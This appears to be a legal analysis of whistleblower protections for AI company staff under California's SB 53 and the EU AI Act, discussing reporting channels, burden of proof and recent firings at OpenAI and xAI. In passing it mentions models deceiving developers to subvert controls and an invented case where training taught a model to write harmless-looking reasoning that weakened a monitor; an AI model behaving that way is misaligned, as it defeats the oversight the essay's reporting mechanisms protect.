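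A training engineer outside the safety team is just as clearly protected when reporting a violation, but protection is uncertain when the company has broken no rule. An engineer who maintains monitors for deceptive behaviour could argue that the job involves managing the risk of a critical safety incident, since one of the four kinds of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls. An engineer who only makes training run faster would struggle to argue this. The staff who know most about a dangerous training method may therefore be unsure, before they report it, whether they are protected.

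Companies often hire contractors as red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The bill's last amendments removed contractors from the definition of a covered employee, so summaries that still include them are out of date. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, concludes that the new provisions therefore do not protect third parties such as red-teamers and auditors.

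Still, calling someone a contractor doesn't always settle their legal status. LawAI thinks people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also believe a good lawyer could make that case for certain contractors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), advises AI developers to check the practices of their contractors and service providers, citing California's expansive definitions of "employee" and of joint employers' liability.

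A red-teamer supplied by a staffing agency who reports a violation could also argue that the general rule in section 1102.5 applies to the AI developer as well as the agency. The section counts a "client employer" as an employer, which broadly means a business that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent clause, so reporting a danger that breaks no law would be riskier. A genuinely independent freelancer could not rely on either section.

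**An employee of an outside evaluation company** may be protected, because section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations by companies other than the employer. If the evaluation company is subject to California employment law, it probably cannot dismiss the employee for telling the Attorney General that a developer misreported the evaluation results. But the developer, which normally isn't the employee's employer, could still end the evaluation company's contract or refuse it access to the next model. Ganz and Koch warn that developers can also use non-disclosure agreements to stop evaluators from taking concerns to a regulator or even the developer's own board.

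An evaluator can compare the tests it ran with the results the developer published. Its employees may therefore have direct evidence of a false filing but less protection than the developer's own staff would have with the same evidence.

A London employee of a California company probably has no protection under either section. LawAI writes that the Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law, while METR refers to "California-based employees". Someone on a California contract who had moved to the London office would meet LawAI's test but not METR's. Someone hired in London on a British contract would meet neither and would have to look to British law for protection, even if the concern was about a California filing written in San Francisco.

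### Reporting inside the company

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

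If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company is exempt from the duty to share it with that person. The statute doesn't expressly forbid telling the accused, but a process that routinely did so would be hard to defend as reasonable.

The duty to inform directors could make it harder for a company to excuse a false filing as a reasonable mistake. Suppose an employee reports through the channel that a published test result is wrong, and the directors receive the report at the end of the quarter. If the company then repeats the result without checking it, it will struggle to show that the new statement was reasonable. Even if the report does not lead to a correction, it is evidence that the company knew of the problem.

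But a company can release a model before the first monthly update is due, and well before the next quarterly report reaches the directors. An employee who fears an imminent release doesn't have to wait, because California lets employees report internally or externally from the start.

An anonymous report may also be traceable to its author. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and that this is easier if only covered employees can use the channel. The report's content can further reduce the number of possible authors. If only five people knew that a team had discarded three failed test runs, a report about those runs must have come from one of them or someone they told.

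SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company could have its in-house lawyers run the channel. LawAI worries that this would deter reports, because those lawyers owe their duty to the company. Reports to them could also fall outside section 1107.1, which protects reports to a person with authority over the employee or to another covered employee who can investigate. A company lawyer may be neither. If the report concerns a violation, the general rule protects it when it goes to any employee with authority to investigate. If it concerns a danger that breaks no law, the covered employee would have to argue that the Legislature cannot have required a channel and left its users unprotected.

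That argument has force, but SB 53 leaves some users of the channel unprotected. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a danger or violation, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, which requires supporting facts as well as honesty. Suppose an employee hears an unsupported rumour that the company faked a safety test, sincerely believes it, and reports it anonymously without looking at the results. This is a proper use of the channel, but if the rumour proves false and the company identifies the employee, LawAI's analysis implies that the employee would have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1.

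The mismatch should rarely be a problem for a safety evaluator who has seen the logs. It is a greater problem for employees who have noticed part of a discrepancy and want someone better informed to check it, which is one of the main uses of an internal channel. They would be safer stating the facts that caused the concern, and noting which came from other people, than just alleging that the company lied.

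The statute requires large developers to open this channel only to covered employees, and smaller frontier developers need not provide one. LawAI argues that section 1102.5 would protect any employee who did use the channel to report a violation, because the people who receive the reports have authority to investigate them.

A developer can go further in its own whistleblowing policy, for example by opening the channel to all staff and contractors or by protecting every report made in good faith. SB 53 doesn't require it to publish such a policy. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, companies commit to telling their workers every year about their whistleblower protection policy. According to METR, the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the competent authorities.

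A promise in an internal policy is weaker than a right in the Labor Code, because the company wrote the policy and can usually change it. The promise would be stronger if a large developer put it in its safety framework, which is legally binding and must already describe the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is implemented. If the framework promised that a named committee would investigate every safety concern, an employee whose concern the committee ignored could report that failure as a separate violation.

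### Recipients outside the company

The main external recipient of reports is California's Attorney General. In a California statute, "Attorney General" ordinarily means the state's own officer. Luskin thought it unclear whether SB 53 meant the state or the federal one, but the distinction matters little because the federal Attorney General would count as a "federal authority" anyway.

That second term isn't defined, and both LawAI and Luskin doubt whether it includes members of Congress. An employee who reports a violation could also rely on section 1102.5, which protects testimony before a public body conducting a hearing or inquiry. Protection is much less certain for a private conversation with a senator about a danger that breaks no law.

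Employees can reach the Attorney General through an existing whistleblower hotline. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists the number as 1-800-952-5225. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* describes the hotline as being for people with information about possible violations of law, and the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority. SB 53 also lets covered employees use it to report dangers that don't break any law. An outside evaluator or an employee in London can call with information about a violation, but calling does not protect them from retaliation.

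LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality for external reports. The hotline statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, partly addresses this by requiring officials to keep the caller's identity, the employer's identity and the information confidential during the initial review. The rule does not apply after that review, so an employee whose report leads to an investigation can't count on confidentiality throughout.

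The Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1 does not list the Office among the recipients for a covered employee's report of a danger, but any employee can report a violation to it under the general rule because it is a government agency. An employee who knows that the company has hidden an incident could therefore tell the Office safely. An employee who foresees a catastrophe should tell the Attorney General instead.

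Neither section protects an employee who goes directly to the press or the public. LawAI notes that SB 53 makes no exception for imminent danger, and Luskin incorrectly describes it as protecting covered employees who "warn the public". The lack of protection for public disclosures is a greater obstacle for many AI whistleblowers than their job titles. Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the open letter addressed the public, and a safety researcher who did the same today could not rely on SB 53, however senior the role or serious the risk.

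The list also omits outside evaluators. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a version of a model with extra safeguards, then publishes the favourable results as though they applied to the released version. An employee who noticed might warn the evaluator, who could quickly confirm the difference and would know which test results it affects. California would protect a report to the Attorney General, but not the direct warning. The employee could name the evaluator in the official report and let the authorities contact them.

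Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people answered, and people who respond to a whistleblowing group may be more worried than most employees. METR advises employees to consult a lawyer before reporting, even internally, and lists organisations that offer free consultations or help with legal fees.

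### How the scope narrowed

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and it initially protected employees much more broadly than the final law does. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), argued that staff had technical knowledge that government bodies lacked and were often "the last line of defense" when commercial incentives outweighed public welfare, and it did not limit this argument to safety teams.

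| | Version of March 2025 | Version of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees in any role | Employees in any role, and contractors | Covered employees, with other employees limited to reports of violations |
| What they may report | A "critical risk", or false or misleading statements about managing it | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of the disclosure rules | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation |
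| Casualty threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 100, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50, from a single incident |
| Outside evaluators | No separate rule | Developers could not prevent them from reporting | No separate rule |
| Who receives notice | All employees | All employees | Covered employees |

The July version would have closed the gap for evaluators. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its July analysis, a developer could not have used a contract to stop a company that assessed catastrophic risk, or that company's employees, from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The provision would not have stopped a developer from dropping an evaluator in retaliation, but it would have addressed the non-disclosure agreements that worry Ganz and Koch.

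The San Francisco Public Press dates most of the narrowing to 2–5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The late amendments halved the casualty threshold, which did not favour the companies, but they also required a danger to arise from a single incident and removed from the definition of catastrophic risk the risk of a model merely assisting a human in a cyberattack. They also excluded risks from lawful federal government activity. A covered employee who thinks a lawful military use of a model could cause mass casualties therefore cannot report it as a catastrophic risk, but can still report any connected violation of SB 53.

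Who asked for these changes isn't public. Senator Scott Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name those involved. Wiener's staff acknowledged talking with TechNet, a technology trade group, and receiving "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill. This doesn't show that either organisation proposed the new definition of a covered employee.

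Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people had the protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies, and that companies also wanted to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public". According to LawAI, a smaller group should also produce better-informed reports, because people responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of catastrophic risk.

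Business groups went further and questioned the need for a special rule. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing law already protected AI employees who reported violations, and that whether conduct was illegal was a clear standard for everyone. They warned that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so people could interpret terms such as "specific and substantial danger" differently. *More on SB 53* also says existing California law offers significant protections, and argues that the new ones have serious side effects.

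These arguments are strongest for reports of dangerous but legal practices. An engineer with no expertise in biology could sincerely misjudge the risk from a model, and an investigation would take up the company's time even if it found nothing. But the existing law the business groups relied on could not have protected employees who reported such practices. One of their examples, section 6310 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, and a model can endanger the public without making the developer's office unsafe.

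The worry about trade secrets and bad publicity is a less persuasive reason to exclude people by job title. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, not to journalists, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the Public Records Act. Requiring reasonable cause also discourages careless accusations. The law could have protected more people under the same conditions without allowing anyone to publish a company's secrets.

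Some of the bill's early supporters criticized the final text. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. That overstates what employees must show, because reasonable cause does not require proof that the disaster will happen. Rosenberg's complaint about who can report is harder to answer. Ganz and Koch similarly object that SB 53 leaves much of the burden of warning about catastrophic risks to an ambiguously defined group of employees, who must risk their jobs to do it.

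## Proving retaliation, and what the courts can order

California mostly protects whistleblowers after a company has retaliated against them. A company can still dismiss an employee on the day it learns of a report, and the employee must then seek a remedy from a court or state labour officials. How well this protects employees depends on what each side must prove and what a judge can order.

Section 1107.1 splits the proof into two steps. The employee must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. A preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. A contributing factor is one that helped lead to the decision, even if it wasn't the main one.

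If the employee succeeds, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same "for legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, which is a higher standard than a preponderance but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Courts don't put percentages on these standards, but as a rough illustration, suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired the employee anyway. The company would win under a preponderance standard but loses under section 1107.1.

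The California Legislature worded this rule inconsistently. The rule requires the contributing factor to be an activity "proscribed by this section", but the section proscribes retaliation, not reporting. The same sentence ends by referring to activities "protected by this section", and the rule only makes sense if both phrases mean the employee's report.

LawAI notes that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code reverses the burden of proof in the same way for any employee who sues over retaliation for reporting that SB 53 has been violated, including employees outside the covered group.

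### An invented dismissal

Suppose a safety evaluator learns that her company released a model without the outside biology test it had promised in its framework. She tells the Attorney General on 3 March. Her manager learns of her report on 10 March, and the company fires her on 24 March. It says it fired her for copying confidential test logs to a personal laptop in January.

Her report qualifies for protection, so she can start on the first step. The two weeks between the manager's discovery and the dismissal suggest a link but could be a coincidence, so she would want more evidence. A message in which the manager wrote that she couldn't be trusted with the next launch would probably be enough. The jury would not have to find that the laptop was a pretext, because the company may have dismissed her over both the laptop and the report.

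The company must then show that it would have dismissed her over the laptop alone. If its security team discovered the copying in January, gave her a warning and closed the matter, the company will struggle to explain why the same conduct deserved dismissal in March. If the team discovered it in February and recommended dismissal on 27 February, and the company had dismissed all four previous offenders, the company should win, even if her manager was glad to see her go.

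If the company had dismissed three of the four previous offenders and warned the other, it would likely have dismissed her even without the report, but showing that her dismissal was likely doesn't meet the standard. The case could depend on how closely her conduct resembled that of the employee who was warned.

If she had reported anonymously, she would have needed evidence that the company knew or suspected the report was hers, because otherwise it couldn't have contributed to the company's decision. Reporting in her own name makes retaliation easier to prove, but it also tells the company whom to retaliate against.

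### What a court can order

By the time a retaliation case reaches trial, the company may have replaced the model the report was about. Section 1107.1 therefore lets a covered employee ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies during the case. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the section, a much lower standard than the one for winning the case.

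The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, meaning the risk that colleagues who saw the dismissal will keep quiet. Compensating the dismissed employee years later would not recover the reports those colleagues withheld. The requirement therefore counters a common employer argument against injunctions in dismissal cases, that the court can award the employee money later.

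The section doesn't list the orders a judge may make. Reinstatement is the obvious one, and it would return the employee to a position to see whether the company corrected its filing. The company could still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, such as breaking a security rule after returning to work.

A company must obey an injunction issued under SB 53 even while it appeals. Section 916 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally halts enforcement of a ruling during an appeal, but SB 53 exempts these injunctions.

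A court may also order the company to pay the attorney's fees of an employee who wins. The section gives a winning company no matching right, which makes suing less risky for the employee. The employee still has to find a lawyer who will accept the possibility of losing. Section 1107.1 doesn't list damages, but it preserves the remedies under all other California laws, and LawAI concludes that an employee who sues for retaliation would be entitled to them.

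The state's own penalties for retaliation are small. According to LawAI, the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the Labor Code, can impose a maximum of $10,000 per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. The $1 million cap applies when a large developer fails to file a compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but not when it retaliates.

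If a company faced only these penalties, it might save money by firing the one employee who could prove a filing was false. LawAI thinks the fine won't deter a large developer, and that any deterrence would have to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

### Equity and old contracts

Much of an AI employee's potential loss is in shares. The $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024 was about 200 times the maximum Labor Code penalty. Shares usually vest (become the employee's property) in stages over several years, so the date of a dismissal can matter as much as the salary.

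In section 1107.2, SB 53 excludes falls in share value from what the whistleblower chapter counts as property damage. The chapter uses property damage only to define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, so the exclusion shouldn't stop a dismissed employee from claiming lost shares as damages, though an employee could misread it that way.

The bans on silencing contracts also matter in court, because a company would struggle to call the breach of a forbidden agreement a "legitimate" reason for dismissal. The bans treat old agreements differently. For reports protected by section 1107.1, a developer may neither enter into such a contract nor enforce one, so it cannot rely on an agreement signed in 2023. For a covered employee's reports under the general rule in section 1102.5, SB 53 forbids the developer only to "enter into" the contract, so a company might argue that its older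 agreements remain enforceable. The employee would answer that section 1102.5 prohibits retaliation for a protected report regardless of the contract.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. An employee on a secret government project may therefore have fewer rights under the law than a colleague whose project has no such contract.

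### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first news of the firings to 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

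OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe the violations or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

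Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If OpenAI's suspicion was right, it had a serious complaint, because the design of an unreleased model is a valuable secret that a company may protect even from well-meaning people.

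In an open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked a story about new model designs to *The Information*, a technology publication. They write that such a leak would have hurt their own work, because they were trying to get AI companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

Each of the three also has a separate explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed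 an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's accusation and the researchers' denial could both be true. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, while OpenAI accuses them of mishandling "sensitive" information. An employee could break an internal rule about sensitive material without revealing a secret. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they are, but Korbak and colleagues write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time".

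### Is talking to METR a protected report?

On the public facts, sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 probably would not protect the three researchers' disclosures. All three would have a good claim to be covered employees, assuming California law governs their contracts, because their jobs dealt with the kinds of risk that SB 53 lists. But METR is a private organisation, and neither section includes private organisations among its recipients. The nearest category is "another covered employee who has authority to investigate". OpenAI gave METR authority to investigate, but METR's staff are not OpenAI employees. The same objection applies to Greenblatt. Courts must read SB 53 liberally, but that is an instruction for interpreting the list of recipients, and a judge would be reluctant to add to it.

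The content of Korbak's disclosures is also a problem for a whistleblower claim. He hasn't said publicly that he told METR about a violation of law or a specific and substantial danger. He describes cooperating with an inquiry his employer had commissioned. That may make the dismissal unfair, but an employee fired for doing their job has a whistleblower claim only if the job included making a protected report.

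The researchers might have a better claim if they had also raised concerns internally. A warning to a manager that OpenAI had broken its safety framework would qualify, as would a well-founded warning of a catastrophic risk. Their letter recalls a culture in which staff could raise safety concerns openly, but it doesn't attribute the firings to a particular warning. Balesni came closest when he wrote on X that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. He was alleging a motive, and a court would still ask what he had reported and to whom.

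If evidence of such a report emerged, OpenAI would have to go much further than it has so far and produce the policies, the findings of its investigation, and examples of how it treated other staff who did similar things. It might struggle to show that it would certainly have fired Korbak under rules it was still writing, or Wang over email access it had failed to withdraw. But OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the reasons the researchers say it gave them. If its file shows that they passed model designs to an outsider, it could meet even the higher standard.

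In the letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out how employees may work with external safety groups. They don't mention SB 53, threaten a lawsuit or ask for the three jobs back. Without a lawsuit, OpenAI has no burden of proof to meet.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI about its decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and that they wanted answers by 13 November. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. Calling the researchers whistleblowers also did not give them any protection under California law.

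The lawmakers also described an earlier episode that fits the statute better. They wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. An executive normally has authority over the employee, so the recipient would qualify. Whether the content would qualify depends on what OpenAI's framework promised at the time and how dangerous the employees had reason to think the models were.

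The firings may have discouraged other staff from speaking. The three wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But even a sympathetic judge might give employees' fear little weight when deciding on an injunction, because SB 53 refers to a chilling effect on employees "asserting their rights under this section", and those rights do not include talking to METR.

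### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has a simpler case in one respect, because he says he raised his concerns inside the company. He sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, gives only his side. Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

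Kim alleges that he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI gave safety too few resources. He says he warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could help someone make bombs or biological weapons, and that it discriminated between racial groups. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". In August 2025 Kim sent a written report on discrimination to the legal department, and he later presented his findings to Elon Musk.

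Kim gave Musk a progress update on Friday 12 September. Kim alleges that Ba fired him the following Monday, telling him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim had been due to demonstrate the work that week with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks later, so Kim can't use it. He relies mainly on section 1102.5, and must show he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of laws that existed in 2025. His lawyers cite a federal statute on spreading information about weapons, a California provision on discrimination in AI systems, and consumer law. The consumer claim comes closest to alleging a gap between what xAI disclosed and what was true, because Kim says he believed the company was telling customers that Grok was safe and unbiased when it was neither.

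xAI has room to contest all this. The weapons claim, as Kim's lawyers frame it, depends on the company knowing, or having reason to know, that users intended violence. The passage they quote on discrimination reads more like a statement of principle than a rule with penalties. Kim doesn't have to prove that xAI broke these laws, but he must show that it was reasonable to think so.

SB 53 would have solved part of this problem. Kim says he joined the safety team full-time in July 2025 and helped collect data on catastrophic risks, which would probably have made him a covered employee. He could then have reported a specific and substantial danger from biological weapons without identifying a statute that xAI had broken. But he spent his final weeks largely on bias, which isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. To win under section 1107.1, he would have had to show that his earlier warnings about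 weapons contributed to his dismissal, even though it came just after a report on something else.

The same two steps of proof apply to Kim's claim under section 1102.5. The timing helps him, and so would shifting explanations for the dismissal. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight write that Hendrycks argued with Ba on the night of the dismissal and told Kim afterwards that Ba had kept changing his reason. Hendrycks's testimony to that effect could be powerful, although xAI would no doubt point out that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded. xAI could also ask why Ba would tolerate nine months of complaints and then retaliate. Kim would probably answer that by September he was reporting to Musk.

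If Kim gets past the first step, xAI must show that it was highly probable he would have lost his job anyway. A project's failure might justify ending it, but is a weaker reason for dismissing someone who, by his own account, had built research tools that teams across the company used every day.

Kim asks for lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages and legal fees, without naming a sum. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned initial public offering, which Claims Journal called the largest ever, so his equity could account for much of the claim.

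Kim's lawyers also allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a coding model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk stepped in. They don't list this among the matters Kim reported, so even if it is true, it may do little to prove retaliation.

### When a report is also a leak

Confidentiality rules make these cases hard because an employee and her company can honestly disagree about what she did. If an evaluator emails test logs to the Attorney General, she considers it a report, while the security team considers it a breach of confidentiality. Section 1107.1 resolves that dispute in the evaluator's favour if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Because the email was itself the report, the company can't fire her for sending it and claim that its reason was "independent" of the report.

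If she sends the same logs to a friend at an outside evaluator, the company gains a separate reason to dismiss her. Even if her motive is the same, the law protects disclosures to the recipient of the first email but not to her friend.

The law is less clear about gathering evidence, because Section 1107.1 protects "disclosing" information but doesn't mention copying it beforehand. If an employee downloads 4,000 files one week before contacting the Attorney General, the company would call it a security breach, even if the employee says it was preparation for the report. The employee's position is much stronger if all the files concern the suspected violation than if some contain designs for the next model.

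Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to assess the dispute. OpenAI can't publish the information it accuses the three researchers of mishandling without spreading it further, and the researchers can't prove their conversations were harmless without revealing what they discussed. Disappearing messages may have left neither side with a full record. A judge could privately examine whatever records remain.

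If the evidence were still unclear after that, the company would lose at the second step, because it carries the heavier burden. But an employee reaches the second step only by proving that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. Someone who spoke only to an evaluator can't prove this, so a company that fired them would not have to prove its reasons under either section.

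## Reporting a breach of the EU AI Act

An engineer who discovers a false safety filing is in a stronger legal position in Dublin than in San Francisco. EU law protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, presumes that an employer who punishes a whistleblower is retaliating, and sometimes allows whistleblowers to go to the press. But unlike California, the EU has no separate protection for people who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

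### How the AI Act borrows its protections

Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) is a single sentence that applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". The detailed rules are in that directive rather than in the Act. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law.

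Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers of general-purpose models. During that year, employees who reported a company for breaking the AI Act had no clear protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the European Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect employees who breached non-disclosure agreements to make such reports. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) describes confidentiality as the main safeguard. The AI Office promised to keep a whistleblower's identity secret, but the Directive did not automatically apply if the company discovered who had made the report.

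Some reports were already protected because they also concerned other EU laws. The Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's examples: product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security. The Directive probably protected an engineer who reported that a model leaked customers' personal data, but probably not one who reported a skipped test for dangerous capabilities.

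In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) argued that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. But the Directive lists the product safety laws it covers in an annex, and the December 2024 version did not include the AI Act. Employees who report now don't need AIWI's argument, since Article 87 has taken effect. Someone who reported in May 2026 and lost their job in October might need it, because protection depends on what the person had reasonable grounds to believe at the time of the report. The date of the breach should matter less, because an employee who reports in December that the company misled the AI Office in March is still reporting after Article 87 took effect.

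The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act just before that date but left Article 87's protections and their starting date unchanged. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 or August 2028, so for now employees have little to report under those rules. The duties on providers of general-purpose models stayed in force. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). With some exceptions, a report about a frontier developer's chatbot therefore now belongs with the AI Office, even if it concerns the product and not the underlying model.

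### Who can report, and how sure they must be

The Directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, whatever their job title. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working for a contractor or supplier. It also protects former staff, as well as job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. The Directive has no equivalent of California's "covered employee" category, so a recruiter who comes across a falsified test result has the same rights as the evaluator who ran the test.

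The Directive also prohibits retaliation against people and organisations connected to the whistleblower. These include relatives and colleagues who could suffer at work, companies that the whistleblower owns or works for, and "facilitators", who confidentially help with the report in a work-related context. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive written before August 2026, note that only individuals can be facilitators, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers does not qualify.

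The Directive's protection for companies connected to a whistleblower fills the gap that California law leaves for outside evaluators. If an evaluation company's employee reported a developer's false filing, the company itself would also be protected, and the listed forms of retaliation include cancelling a contract for goods or services. Refusing access to the next model is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and a refusal prompted by the report could also count.

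Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They don't need proof, because the Directive covers reasonable suspicions, including suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal them. An employee could therefore warn the AI Office that the company is about to send it a false report. But sincerely believing an unsupported rumour is not enough, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

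### What counts as a breach

Under Article 5 of the Directive, a breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. Koivula and Koch read this as covering attempts to get around the wording of the law.

Much of the difference from California comes from the AI Act itself. SB 53 mostly holds developers to what they have published, whereas the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks from such models. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists these duties along with others on cybersecurity, incident reporting and technical documentation.

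In the earlier invented case, an unmentioned training method taught a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which weakened the monitor. SB 53's disclosure rules permit this. In the EU, an engineer could report it as a failure to reduce a systemic risk, regardless of what the framework promised. The engineer would need grounds to believe that the weaker monitor left a serious risk inadequately controlled, but would not have to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) objects that SB 53 restricts what employees can report by listing specific ways a catastrophe might happen, and recommends leaving the list open.

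The purpose test also covers conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Suppose a developer describes a strong safeguard to the AI Office, releases the model with that safeguard, and switches it off the next day, as planned from the start. Everything in the filing was true when the company sent it, but the plan defeated the filing's purpose, which was to let the AI Office judge the model that people would use. An employee could report this even if the company's lawyers had concluded that it broke no rule.

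But the purpose test only determines whether the employee is protected. It doesn't add to the company's duties, so the AI Office might receive a protected report about conduct it has no power to penalise. The employee must also connect the conduct to a particular rule. If a company runs a weak but lawful test and describes it accurately, an employee's view that it should have run a better one isn't information about a breach. A covered employee in California might still be able to report the same facts as a danger.

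Models that never leave the company are the hardest case. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether an employee could report risks that arise only from internal use. The Code of Practice helps a little, because its signatories' safety frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using. But the Code is voluntary, and outsiders know least about the models affected by this uncertainty.

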